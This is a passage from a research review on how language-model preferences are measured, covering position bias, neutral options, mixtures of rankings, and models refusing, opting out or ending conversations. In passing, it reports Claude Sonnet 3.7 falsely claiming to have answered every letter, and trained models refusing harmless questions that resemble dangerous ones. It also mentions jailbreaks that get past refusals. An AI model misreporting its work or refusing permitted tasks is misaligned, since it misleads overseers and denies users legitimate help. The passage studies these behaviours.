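The proxy can fail in both directions. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs has ranked them as equal, but scores 0 on that pair. The woman who finds every weight on pay from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable has not ranked jobs A and B, but she scores 1 if she always takes the better-paid job when she is unsure.

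Decisiveness also depends on how strongly a language model's raw scores respond to a given difference in value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured this for 12 models that chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk. One percentage point of extra return widened the gap between the raw scores of the two labels by 1.48 in Google's Gemma 4 and by 0.04 in the small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. If two portfolios differ in overall value by the equivalent of two points of return, Gemma 4 should pick the better one 95% of the time once the effect of position is removed, for a decisiveness of 0.90. Llama should pick it 52% of the time, for a decisiveness of 0.04. Yet both models gave the higher probability to the better portfolio in every pair where one had a higher return and lower risk. Llama's answers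 are noisy, but its low decisiveness is not evidence that it leaves pairs unranked.

Nutter and colleagues interpret low decisiveness as damage. They trained language models on invented documents to give them particular behaviours, then measured decisiveness over 500 unrelated items. It fell from 65% to 33% in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and from 85% to 42% in Llama 3.3 70B. The fall was smaller when they trained the same behaviours into an earlier version of each model and transferred the changes. Because they calculate decisiveness from fitted Thurstonian utilities, the fall could reflect more ties, more unranked pairs, more noise or smaller raw scores, though the training may well have done damage.

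### Whether picking by position means indifference

Mazeika and colleagues found that when a language model had no clear favourite between two options, it often gave the same letter after the options were swapped. OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to answer "A", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". For example, GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. Pooling the two orders gives each option 50% of the choices, but several different states could produce that result.

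| State of the language model | Picks the car when listed first | Picks the car when listed second | If the money rises to $3,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, picks at random | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | takes the money |
| Indifferent, picks by position | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | takes the money |
| Cannot rank them | either of these patterns | either of these patterns | may not change |
| Slightly prefers the car, but position outweighs this | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | may not change |
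| Picks the first option whatever it is | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | does not change |

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models have learned to pick by position as a way of expressing indifference when they must choose. As evidence, they report that averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices across many models. GPT-4o also responded to the content of the options. It took the money in both orders when the amount rose to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount fell to $1,000.

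This rules out the bottom row of the table, but not the row above it. Suppose the car's raw score is 1 unit higher than the money's, so GPT-4o would pick the car 73% of the time if position had no effect. Suppose also that the first option gets a bonus of 6 units. GPT-4o then picks the car 99.9% of the time when it is first and 0.7% of the time when it is second. The average is 50.3%, and if each order were asked ten times, all twenty answers would usually be "A". Averaging the orders would improve predictions in this case too, because it cancels the bonus. And since $10,000 is more than three times $3,000, the change could outweigh a large bonus.

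If the raw scores are available, a researcher can average them instead of the choice shares. In the example, the car leads by 7 units in one order and trails by 5 in the other, so the average is the correct lead of 1. Buchanan and Foster use this correction, which assumes that position adds the same amount in both orders.

They also tested what happens when the options are equal, by offering the same portfolio under both labels. In 9 of the 12 models, the less popular label received under 5% of the choices on average. It received about 0.5% for GPT-4o, but 42% for the small Llama 3.1 model. Mazeika and colleagues are therefore right that many language models pick by position when the options are equal. But a model that picks by position isn't necessarily indifferent, since it might do the same when it can't rank the options or only slightly prefers one.

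It is less clear how often position overrides a real preference. Buchanan and Foster say that models show this bias only when the portfolios are identical, so it costs the investor nothing. But their statistical model applies the same position effect to every pair. In Qwen 3 14B, the effect on identical portfolios was equivalent to roughly 12 percentage points of expected return, and returns ranged only from 2% to 18%. A constant effect of that size would override many real differences. Either the effect shrinks as soon as the options differ, which would support Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation, or it matters much more than Buchanan and Foster suggest.

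A simple next step would be to add a sweetener by raising the money from $3,000 to $3,100. If GPT-4o picks $3,100 over $3,000 but still answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,100 and the car, it was not indifferent between $3,000 and the car. The raw scores could help to show why. If the model adds a fixed bonus for position, each extra $100 should move the scores a little towards the money, even while the answer stays the same.

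Other irrelevant features can outweigh weak preferences. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two, the relative odds of those two changed. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a 5.6-fold change in the odds, enough to turn an even split into 85 to 15. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities they estimated for GPT-4o hardly changed when they altered the language, phrasing, punctuation or labels of the prompts. But they measured this by the correlation between utilities across outcomes, which mostly reflects large differences, such as that between receiving a kayak and an asteroid impact. Many weak preferences could reverse without lowering the correlation much.

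### Probability on the offered labels

Buchanan and Foster measure completeness differently, as the probability that the next token is one of the offered labels. If a language model gives 60% to "A", 30% to "B" and 10% to everything else, its completeness is 0.9. Most of their models are almost perfectly complete by this measure. The Qwen, Gemma 4 and Ministral models score above 0.999, while Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.758.

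Buchanan and Foster describe the measure as "menu adherence". The name fits because a program that tossed a coin and printed "A" or "B" would score a perfect 1 without ranking anything. A low score doesn't necessarily mean indecision, because a model might begin its answer with an asterisk for bold type or a word such as "Option". Buchanan and Foster found that their results held up when they changed the prompts to allow for such formatting, but the score still doesn't show what the remaining tokens express.

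The completeness score also changes with temperature. Suppose Llama 3.1 70B gave 75.8% of the probability to one label and the rest to a single other token. Halving the temperature would raise its completeness to 91%, but the raw scores and any ranking based on them would stay the same.

Raw scores can't reveal a gap in the ordinary sense, because in any single prompt one label's score must be higher than the other's or equal to it. Buchanan and Foster's test of continuity has a similar limitation. They took a portfolio that a model ranked below a reference portfolio, improved it in small steps to one that the model ranked above the reference, and checked that the model's choice switched somewhere along the way. The choice switched in every case where they could run the test. But someone who couldn't rank a wide range of these portfolios against the reference would also have to switch somewhere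 if she had to choose at every step.

### How forced choice makes a gap look like error

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains how forced choice can make a rational person look irrational when she can't rank some options. Its example is people who compare pairs of answers from a language model so that developers can train a reward model on their choices. They usually have to pick one answer, even if they find the two incomparable, and someone who faces the same pair again may pick the other one. Her recorded choices then break the rule that she can't prefer x to y and also y to x. They also violate negative transitivity, as the small-improvement pattern does. An AI system that assumes she has complete preferences will conclude that her rationality is limited. This worries Benavoli and colleagues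 because a system that considers a person irrational may have less reason to defer to her.

A worked example shows how the mistake arises. Suppose the woman with the two job offers answers three questions equally often. She splits evenly between A and B, splits evenly between A+ and B, and always takes A+ over A. A researcher fits her answers with the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's that developers often use to train reward models:

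P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(y) − u(x))).

She has no preference between A and B, and she never takes A over A+, which is better in every respect. The best fit nevertheless ranks A+ first, B second and A third. It predicts that she takes B over A 68% of the time, A+ over B 68% of the time and A+ over A 82% of the time. This would mean that she prefers B to A but often chooses against that preference, and that she takes A over A+ 18% of the time. If she had answered each question only ten times, the researcher might not notice that the model was wrong, because it gives a 14% chance that she would choose A+ over A all ten times.

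The argument depends on her varying her choices, since she would look perfectly rational if she always took the better-paid job. A researcher who forces a language model to choose and attributes every reversal to noise can make the same mistake.

### One ordering or several

Some reversals may follow a pattern that noise around one ranking can't explain. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such patterns in seven open-weight language models. The models compared every pair from each of four lists of 50 items. Two of the lists had questions with correct answers, which were which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. For the other two, the models chose which joke was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, in cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. Chawla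 and colleagues used four versions of each prompt, showed the options in both orders, and labelled them with random letters.

Chawla and colleagues tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a language model that picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, should pick x over z at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. For almost every combination of model and list, violations were larger than a single ordering with sampling noise would produce. They persisted within a single prompt and a single order, so differences between prompts or orders can't fully explain them. The average excess ranged from about 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on cities to about 9 points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas.

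Chawla and colleagues say that these results rule out any single ordering whose noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. They present Mazeika and colleagues' model as one of this kind, but it gives each outcome its own variance, which is enough to violate the condition. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula then gives 60% for x over y and 92% for y over z, but only 69% for x over z. However, the model can't produce a cycle of majorities. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B produced one in the moral dilemmas. It usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Such cycles are better evidence against a single ordering than most of the violations the test counts.

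As an alternative, they fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, the language model first draws ordering k with probability π_k. Then, with probability α_k, it picks at random, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ordering's utilities u_k:

P(x over y) = Σ_k π_k × [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(u_k(y) − u_k(x))) ].

An effective number of orderings summarizes each fit. Two equally likely orderings count as 2, while two with a 90-10 split count as about 1.4.

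| Language model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

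An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly. The highest values are also uncertain because they are close to the limit of five orderings. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

Adding orderings never worsens the fit to the same data, so Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture matched or beat a single ordering, with and without the allowance for random picks. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities. They attribute the small gains to the models having close to one ordering on those lists. But their fits found several orderings in five of the seven models for jokes and in four for cities, so the extra orderings there did little to improve predictions.

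The results for factual questions also show that several orderings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B's most heavily weighted ordering puts it 41st, and two others, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture of orderings from noise correlated across items, and that nobody has yet checked the orderings against a model's written reasoning or internal activity.

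Even if the orderings are real, they don't make the preferences incomplete. In the theory that Dubra and colleagues developed from Aumann's work, all of an agent's utility functions must agree before it prefers one option to another. In the mixture, however, the language model draws one complete ordering for each answer and uses it to choose. The random picks don't represent gaps in the preferences either, because within an ordering they are equally likely for every pair.

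Forced choices make it hard to tell incomplete preferences from a mixture of complete rankings. Suppose a language model ranks jobs by two scores, one of them for pay, and gives pay a weight of 0.3 half the time and 0.7 the other half. It picks job A over job B only when the weight is 0.7, so it picks A half the time. Now add 2 points to both of A's scores and call the improved job A+. The model always picks A+ over A, but the extra points aren't enough to beat B when the weight is 0.3, so it still picks A+ over B only half the time. A mixture of complete rankings can therefore produce the same small-improvement pattern that would show a single stable ranking to be incomplete.

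A researcher could look for a difference by asking the language model to choose between A and B, and between A+ and B, in the same prompt. If the model uses one ranking for the whole answer, it should never pick A over B and then B over A+, but someone who can't rank the jobs and picks on a whim might. The researcher could also let the model say that it can't rank the jobs, which it would have no reason to do if it drew a complete ranking each time.

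## Giving language models an "equal" or "it depends" option

A language model can report that it has no preference between two options only if the prompt allows it. Some researchers therefore add a neutral option, such as "equal", "it depends" or "prefer not to answer", and record the neutrality rate, the share of comparisons in which the model picks that option.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality, with American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) rechecked this result by adding a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of the same 11 countries and in both orders. On a four-point scale from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly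 prefer Option B", GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", it chose the midpoint every time, and all 11 countries got the same score.

The four-point scale exaggerates small leanings. The weakest answer available, "somewhat prefer", counts as 0.33 or 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model with a tiny but consistent leaning would get the same scores as one with a moderate preference.

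Khan and colleagues take the midpoint answers to mean that GPT-4o values all lives equally. But "no preference" is also a correct answer for someone who can't rank the options, and a model may have learned to give that answer regardless of which option it would otherwise choose. Khan and colleagues also only compared one life with one life, whereas Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for lives in another. A useful follow-up would ask GPT-4o to choose between saving two people from one country and one from another. If it values all lives equally, it should save the two.

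A neutral midpoint sometimes matters less. Khan and colleagues also had five models rate job applicants' cover letters on four-, five- and six-point scales, of which only the five-point scale had a midpoint. The scale made a significant difference for five of the six cultural traits they varied, but the effects were small, at 0.03 to 0.09 on ratings rescaled to 0–1.

### Sixteen values and 3,000 dilemmas

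Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 language models neutral options in *Mind the Gap*, a study of whether the values a model endorses in the abstract (its stated preferences) match its choices in concrete cases (its revealed preferences). They used the 16 values in Chiu and colleagues' LitmusValues framework, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models.

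To measure the stated preferences, Mahajan and colleagues had each model compare every pair of values in both orders and with five wordings, then ranked the values by how often each one won. To measure the revealed preferences, they had the model choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as what an AI system should do while monitoring a clinical trial. Another language model had already labelled the values that supported each action. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other. The researchers converted these results into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players, and ranked the values again.

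Both tasks had a forced version and a version with two neutral options, "equal" and "it depends / cannot decide". Mahajan and colleagues compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With 16 values, unrelated rankings give a correlation beyond ±0.5 about one time in twenty.

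| Stated preferences | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| forced | forced | varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| neutral options | forced | markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| neutral options | neutral options | near zero or negative for many models |

The neutrality rate for stated preferences ranged from 48.2% to 100%. Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "it depends", while Gemma 3 4B chose "equal" in about 70% of cases. The Mistral 3 8B models gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choice often hides uncertainty or indifference, and that neutral options in the abstract comparisons filter out weak preferences.

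They also report that more capable models had higher correlations when only the stated preferences could be neutral (ρ = 0.58, p = 0.02). This was one of six such tests and used 16 models. The Pearson correlation for the same data was 0.42 and not significant (p = 0.11).

### How dropping neutral answers changes the ranking

The rise and the fall in correlation both depend on how Mahajan and colleagues scored the neutral answers. They dropped them all before ranking the values because keeping them would have produced too many ties. To see how much this can matter, suppose a model compares four values and answers ten times for each pair.

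| Pair | Picks the first | Picks the second | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection and truthfulness | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Protection and privacy | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthfulness and privacy | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Protection and creativity | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Truthfulness and creativity | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Privacy and creativity | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose also that its choices in the dilemmas rank protection first, then truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The correlation between the two rankings depends on what the researcher does with the neutral answers:

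- If she drops them, creativity has one win and no losses, so its win rate is 100%. Protection has 95%, truthfulness 50% and privacy 0%. Creativity moves from last place to first, and ρ is −0.2.
- If she counts each neutral answer as half a win for both values, protection has 78%, creativity 52%, truthfulness 50% and privacy 20%, and ρ is 0.4.
- If the model's single pick of creativity had been neutral too, creativity would have no win rate after the neutral answers were dropped. The researcher would have to leave it out, and the other three values would match the dilemmas perfectly, with ρ = 1.

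If the model picked by position whenever it would otherwise have answered neutrally, forced choice would give about the same result as counting each neutral answer as half a win. Dropping the neutral answers instead can change the correlation from 0.4 to either 1 or −0.2, depending on one answer out of 60.

The rise for Llama 3.1 405B probably has a similar cause. The dropped comparisons are likely to be those in which a forced answer depended on wording or order, just as people who could defer skipped the comparisons they found hardest. The match between a model's firm statements and its choices is still useful to know about. But the 0.7 describes only the comparisons in which the model gave a firm answer, while the ranking covers all 16 values.

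The correlation falls because there is too little data. A model that is neutral in 98% of the dilemmas leaves only 60 choices for ranking 16 values, so its ranking depends heavily on which values happened to appear in those 60. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in such cases. However, noise should pull the correlation towards zero, not consistently below it. Clearly negative correlations would suggest that the remaining dilemmas were unusual. For instance, a model might choose only when one action was plainly dangerous, and it would then favour the values behind the safer action regardless of its general priorities.

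A simple control would be to rank the values from the forced answers again, using only the comparisons in which the model also picked a side when it had a neutral option. If the correlation rose or fell as much as before, the selection of comparisons would be enough to explain the change.

Dropping neutral answers may also have affected another experiment in the same paper. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking, told it always to follow the higher-ranked value, and presented the dilemmas again. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often made the match worse. They suggest that such an instruction is too weak to override a model's existing tendencies. The instruction also imposed a strict order on all 16 values, even though the models had given neutral answers in about half or more of the comparisons used to produce it.

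### What "equal" and "it depends" can mean

The two neutral options are a poor match for indifference and incompleteness. One of the five wordings offers "Depends / cannot decide", and another offers "It depends / cannot say without more details". A model that needs more information will therefore choose the same option as one that has all the information but can't rank the values.

For abstract values, "it depends" may be the correct answer. Someone might put privacy above security when the police want to read her letters, and security above privacy when an airline scans her luggage. She can rank the two in each situation but not in general. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects were in a similar position when they compared gambles with hidden payoffs, and many answered "I don't know".

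The dilemmas supply much of the missing context, so they are better suited to detecting gaps in preferences. Missing details are a less likely explanation for the Mistral models' neutral answers to them, though a general tendency to hedge would also produce those answers. To test whether a model lacks information, a researcher could add facts to a dilemma one at a time. If it does, it should eventually choose an action.

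"Equal" is ambiguous as well. In the dilemmas, it meant that both actions were "equally valid/invalid". A person can find two actions equally valid and still prefer one.

If "equal" means indifference, it must be transitive, so the 16 values must fall into groups in which every pair is equal. A model that calls about 70% of the 120 pairs equal would then need to have about 13 of the values in one group. If the largest group had 12 values, at most 72 pairs (60%) could be equal. A group of 13 would allow up to 81 (67.5%), and a group of 14 would give at least 91 (76%). If the model called A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred A to C, it would be using "equal" for something other than indifference, or making mistakes. Answers of "it depends" don't have to form such groups, because being unranked is not transitive.

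### A neutral option in tests of social bias

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, seem to find that a neutral option makes little difference to measured bias. They forced language models to choose in comparisons designed to reveal bias, then repeated the questions with a third option, "Prefer not to answer". They measured bias by the parity gap, which is 0% if a model favours both sides equally and 100% if it always favours the same side. They report that the neutral option rarely shifted the gap by more than 5 percentage points.

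Their detailed results for gender, from ten models, are less uniform.

| Benchmark | What the model decides | Neutrality rate | Models whose gap moved at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | which sentence is odder | 0.4% to 19.6% | 1 of 10 |
| RedditBias | which sentence is odder | 0.5% to 43.6% | 4 of 10 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | whether a man or a woman wrote an abusive text | 0% to 84.0% | 3 of 10 |
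| DiscrimEvalGen | whether a man or a woman should get a benefit, such as a kidney | 38.4% to 98.0% | 6 of 10 |
| BBQ | who had a certain role, when the text doesn't say | 80.5% to 99.7% | 9 of 10 |

The gap changed in 23 of the 50 cases, and 15 of those were on the two benchmarks where models chose the neutral option most often. Llama 3.1 70B's gap on DiscrimEvalGen fell from 77.4% to 32.6%. So the neutral option made little difference mainly where models rarely chose it.

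The scoring may explain why the gap sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Marcuzzi and colleagues asked each question 25 times in each order, dropped the neutral answers and calculated the share of the remaining answers that went to each side. If all 25 answers were neutral, they scored the question as an even split, which shrinks the gap. If only some were neutral, and these replaced answers in which the model would otherwise have wavered, the remaining answers would be more one-sided and the gap would grow. The gap for Qwen 3.6 35B rose from 69.2% to 81.8% on RedditBias, where 36% of its answers were neutral, and fell from 34.2% to 5.4% on BBQ, where 95% were neutral.

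In one case, the even-split rule could account for the whole change. Qwen 2.5 32B gave neutral answers 99.7% of the time on BBQ. If its few other answers were spread evenly over the questions, about 93% of the sets of 25 would contain only neutral answers. Even if its leanings stayed the same, its gap would then fall from 6.2% to about 0.4%, which is what Marcuzzi and colleagues found.

The study also differs from *Mind the Gap* in what it compares. Marcuzzi and colleagues ask the same questions with and without a neutral option and measure an average leaning, which barely changes when two closely matched items swap places. Mahajan and colleagues compare rankings from two different tasks, and a few such swaps can greatly change a rank correlation. The neutral options also differ in meaning, since someone with a firm preference can still prefer not to answer.

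A model that expresses indecision may still favor one option. Marcuzzi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they were choosing at random. On StereoSet, when such signs appeared in both orders of the options, the models picked the same sentence both times in 59% to 82% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from fair coin tosses. The search terms included common words such as "either", so some of this reasoning may not have indicated a random choice. When the researchers asked for a random answer, Llama 3.1 70B still had a gap of 58.8%, almost unchanged, while GPT-OSS 120B's gap fell to 2.8%.

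### Wording and position of the neutral option

Both studies always listed the neutral options last, so their rates of neutral answers may partly reflect position. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, varied the position of "unknown" in a Korean version of BBQ. The rate of "unknown" answers was 92.6% when this option came first and about 95% when it came later, and changing only the position changed the answer to 7.8% of the questions.

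Han also trained the model to write shorter answers with fewer lists. The training data had nothing to do with abstaining, but the model then named a person more often on ambiguous questions, by 0.82 percentage points on average. Control models trained on the same prompts with the original long answers named a person 1.53 points less often than before. These differences are small, but they show that training not aimed at preferences can change a neutrality rate.

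In the same paper, Han splits the rate of stereotyped answers into two factors:

stereotyped share of all answers = share not neutral × stereotyped share of those.

He warns that a change in the last factor does not show a change in preference if the model now answers a different set of questions. Suppose a model favours one side 90% of the time on half the questions and has no leaning on the rest. When forced to choose, it picks that side 70% of the time overall. If it can give a neutral answer and does so on the second half, it picks that side in 90% of its remaining answers. The same warning applies to the rankings in *Mind the Gap*.

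Offering a neutral option may encourage neutral answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models to state a decision on moral dilemmas in their own words, without listing any answers. A second model recorded the decision in each response or marked the response as "no clear commitment", and 97.5% of the responses committed to a course of action. *Mind the Gap* found high rates of neutrality, but the contrast is only suggestive because it used different dilemmas and models, and Huang's prompt asked for a decision.

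Huang also reworded yes-or-no questions about the same dilemmas and modelled the effect as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s)).

Here θ is how much more acceptable the model rates one action than the other, m is how much the wording shifts its choice, and s is how gradually its answers change as θ changes. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. If the model rates the two actions equally (θ = 0), it picks the first one 88% of the time with one wording and 12% with the other. If θ is 0.6, it picks the first action at least 98% of the time with either wording. Rewording therefore matters most when the ratings are nearly equal, which is also when one would expect neutral answers.

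### Neutral answers and measured coherence

Language models can look very coherent when they are forced to choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to the choices of seven models on each of four topics. The rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, with a minimum of 88.9%. This predictability is compatible with high neutrality rates, because even a weak leaning makes forced choices predictable if it is consistent.

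The effect of neutral answers on measured coherence depends on the measure. GPT-4o answered "no preference" for all the pairs of countries that Khan and colleagues tried. Those answers contain no preference cycles, so GPT-4o is perfectly coherent when coherence is measured by counting cycles. It scores zero on Mazeika and colleagues' measure of decisiveness. A rank correlation is undefined because all the countries tie.

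Neutral options could still help explain incoherence. Chawla and colleagues found a preference cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's forced choices about whom a runaway car should hit. A researcher could ask the model the same three questions with an "equal" option added. If it answered "equal" to any of them, forced choice may have created the cycle. If it made the same three choices again, forced choice could not have been the cause.

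## When language models refuse to choose or say they have no preferences

When a researcher asks a language model to choose between two tasks, such as writing a poem or writing a crossword, the model may do something other than pick one or answer "equal". At least four responses can look like indecision, and they are easy to confuse.

| Response | Example | What it implies about the pair |
|---|---|---|
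| Refusing the question | "I can't help with that comparison" | nothing, since the model may have a firm preference |
| Opting out of a task | picks "do nothing" over the crossword | it apparently ranks the exit above the crossword |
| Denying preferences | "As an AI, I don't have preferences" | nothing specific, since the same answer fits any pair |
| Reporting no ranking | "Neither is better, and they aren't equally good" | the pair is unranked, if the report is accurate |

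Training can produce the first three whether or not the model has a gap in its ranking. When developers reward an answer, they make similar answers to similar prompts more likely. A model rewarded for refusing dangerous requests may refuse any question that resembles one, or choose an opt-out answer if one is available. A model rewarded for denying that it has preferences may do so whenever a question mentions them. The model can do either without comparing the options, so neither behavior shows whether it could rank them.

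In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) adapted a questionnaire on human wellbeing for language models. Most of the commercial models they tried declined to answer up to 80–100% of the time. They attribute this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional terms. They argue that if developers reward a model for denying that it has some property, the denial isn't evidence that the model lacks it, just as a trained claim of suffering wouldn't show that the model suffers. A model may also learn to make such denials from text that another model wrote.

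They add that models trained to express uncertainty about themselves may give artificially neutral answers, so training could also produce an imitation of the fourth response. But a real gap in preferences applies to a particular pair of options. A model might be unable to rank the poem against the crossword and still prefer both to sorting 160 words alphabetically, whereas a trained phrase should appear whatever the options are.

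### Tasks with a way out

In tests reported in its May 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. The tasks varied in difficulty, topic, type and likely impact, and some were ways of opting out, such as "Do nothing" or "Discontinue this interaction". Anthropic turned the choices into Elo ratings and used the average rating of the opt-out tasks as a zero point.

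Scores were below zero for 87.2% of the harmful tasks and 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. A task scores below zero if the model would take the exit more than half the time, whether slightly more or always, so these percentages are not exit rates.

Opus 4 could opt out only in pairs where opting out was one of the two options, so it couldn't do so when choosing between two poems. A fitted ranking rates every task, so a task that the model couldn't rank against doing nothing would still get a rating, probably near zero. Zero is neutral only if the model is indifferent to doing nothing, which is doubtful for a system trained to be helpful.

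Anthropic also tested which conversations Opus 4 would actually end. Another model played 850 simulated users, and Opus 4 could end the conversation at any time. It most often ended those involving harmful requests, privacy violations or sexual content, and least often those about coding, legal advice or explaining concepts.

When two copies of Opus 4 talked freely to each other with no way to stop, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or spiritual themes by turn 30. When the copies could stop, they did so after about 7 turns, typically before reaching those themes. A tendency that looks strong in conversations without an exit may therefore hardly appear when a model can leave.

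Anthropic tested task preferences again for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, using 3,600 synthetic tasks. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results, reports that helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the choices. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested, while Opus 4 had leaned towards easier tasks. These correlations show which tasks a model ranks higher, but finding out which tasks it would rather skip requires comparing them with an option to opt out.

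In a small replication in March 2026, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose among the ten tasks Anthropic had published as examples of Opus 4's favourites and least favourites, plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". One version let them answer in free text and refuse both options, while the other used a fixed format that forced them to pick one.

In free text, both models often refused to choose between two disliked tasks. When Haiku was asked to choose between Holocaust denial and a plan to indoctrinate students, it turned down both, said that it had no hidden preferences between bad options, and called the question a test. This answer combines a refusal to choose with a denial of any preference, and it might also be a true report that Haiku prefers neither task to the other.

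Forcing the models to choose did not change which tasks they preferred to "Do nothing", so the broad division between acceptable and unacceptable tasks stayed the same when they could no longer decline. It did change how strongly some tasks were preferred or dispreferred to "Do nothing", by more than sampling error would explain. The models only had to name a task, not carry it out.

### Leaving without refusing

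*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) measures refusing and leaving separately. A model refuses if it does not do what the user wants, and leaves if it uses an exit the researchers provide. They tried three exits: a tool that ends the conversation, a phrase with the same effect, and an inserted question about whether the model wants to leave.

When given a way to leave real conversations between users and older chatbots, three open-weight models left 0.28% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method of leaving. Ensign and colleagues think the true range is lower, about 0.06% to 7%, because models left more often when another model had written the earlier replies, and because 22% of the exits were false alarms when models were asked directly whether they wanted to leave.

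Up to 13% of conversations led to an exit without a refusal. For two of the ways to exit, this figure is an estimate, the chance of leaving multiplied by the chance of not refusing. If a model refuses half the time and leaves half the time, the estimate is 25%, even if the model leaves only when it would have refused. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, give stronger evidence that leaving and refusing are different responses, because they tended to lower the refusal rate but raise the exit rate.

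Models also left conversations for reasons other than harmful requests. Some left when a user insisted on being the assistant, and one left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake and it lost confidence in its answers. Like people who defer a choice, models that leave may clearly prefer to do so.

Tagliabue and Dung gave three Claude models a milder way to opt out. Each model was placed in a virtual building with four rooms of letters, where it could read letters, change rooms, or wait in the hallway. Room A had letters on topics the model had said it liked, room D had criticism of the model, and the other two had coding problems and repetitive tasks. The rooms changed places between sessions. In some sessions, after four letters, entering A began to cost ten times as much as entering D. In others, entering D began to pay ten times as much as entering A.

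| Model | Letters read from A and D, free | When A cost more | When D paid more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | no clear favourite | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Opus 4's behaviour matched its stated interests most closely, but it also spent much of its time waiting. In one session with rewards, it stopped in the hallway and wrote that it should resist collecting coins. Sonnet 3.7 waited for a different reason. In over 95% of test runs, it stopped exploring and claimed to have answered every letter, though many were left. Waiting therefore isn't a reliable sign of indecision. Tagliabue and Dung measured preferences by each room's share of the letters read, so waiting didn't count, much as neutral answers don't count when they are dropped.

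### Refusals that follow a ranking

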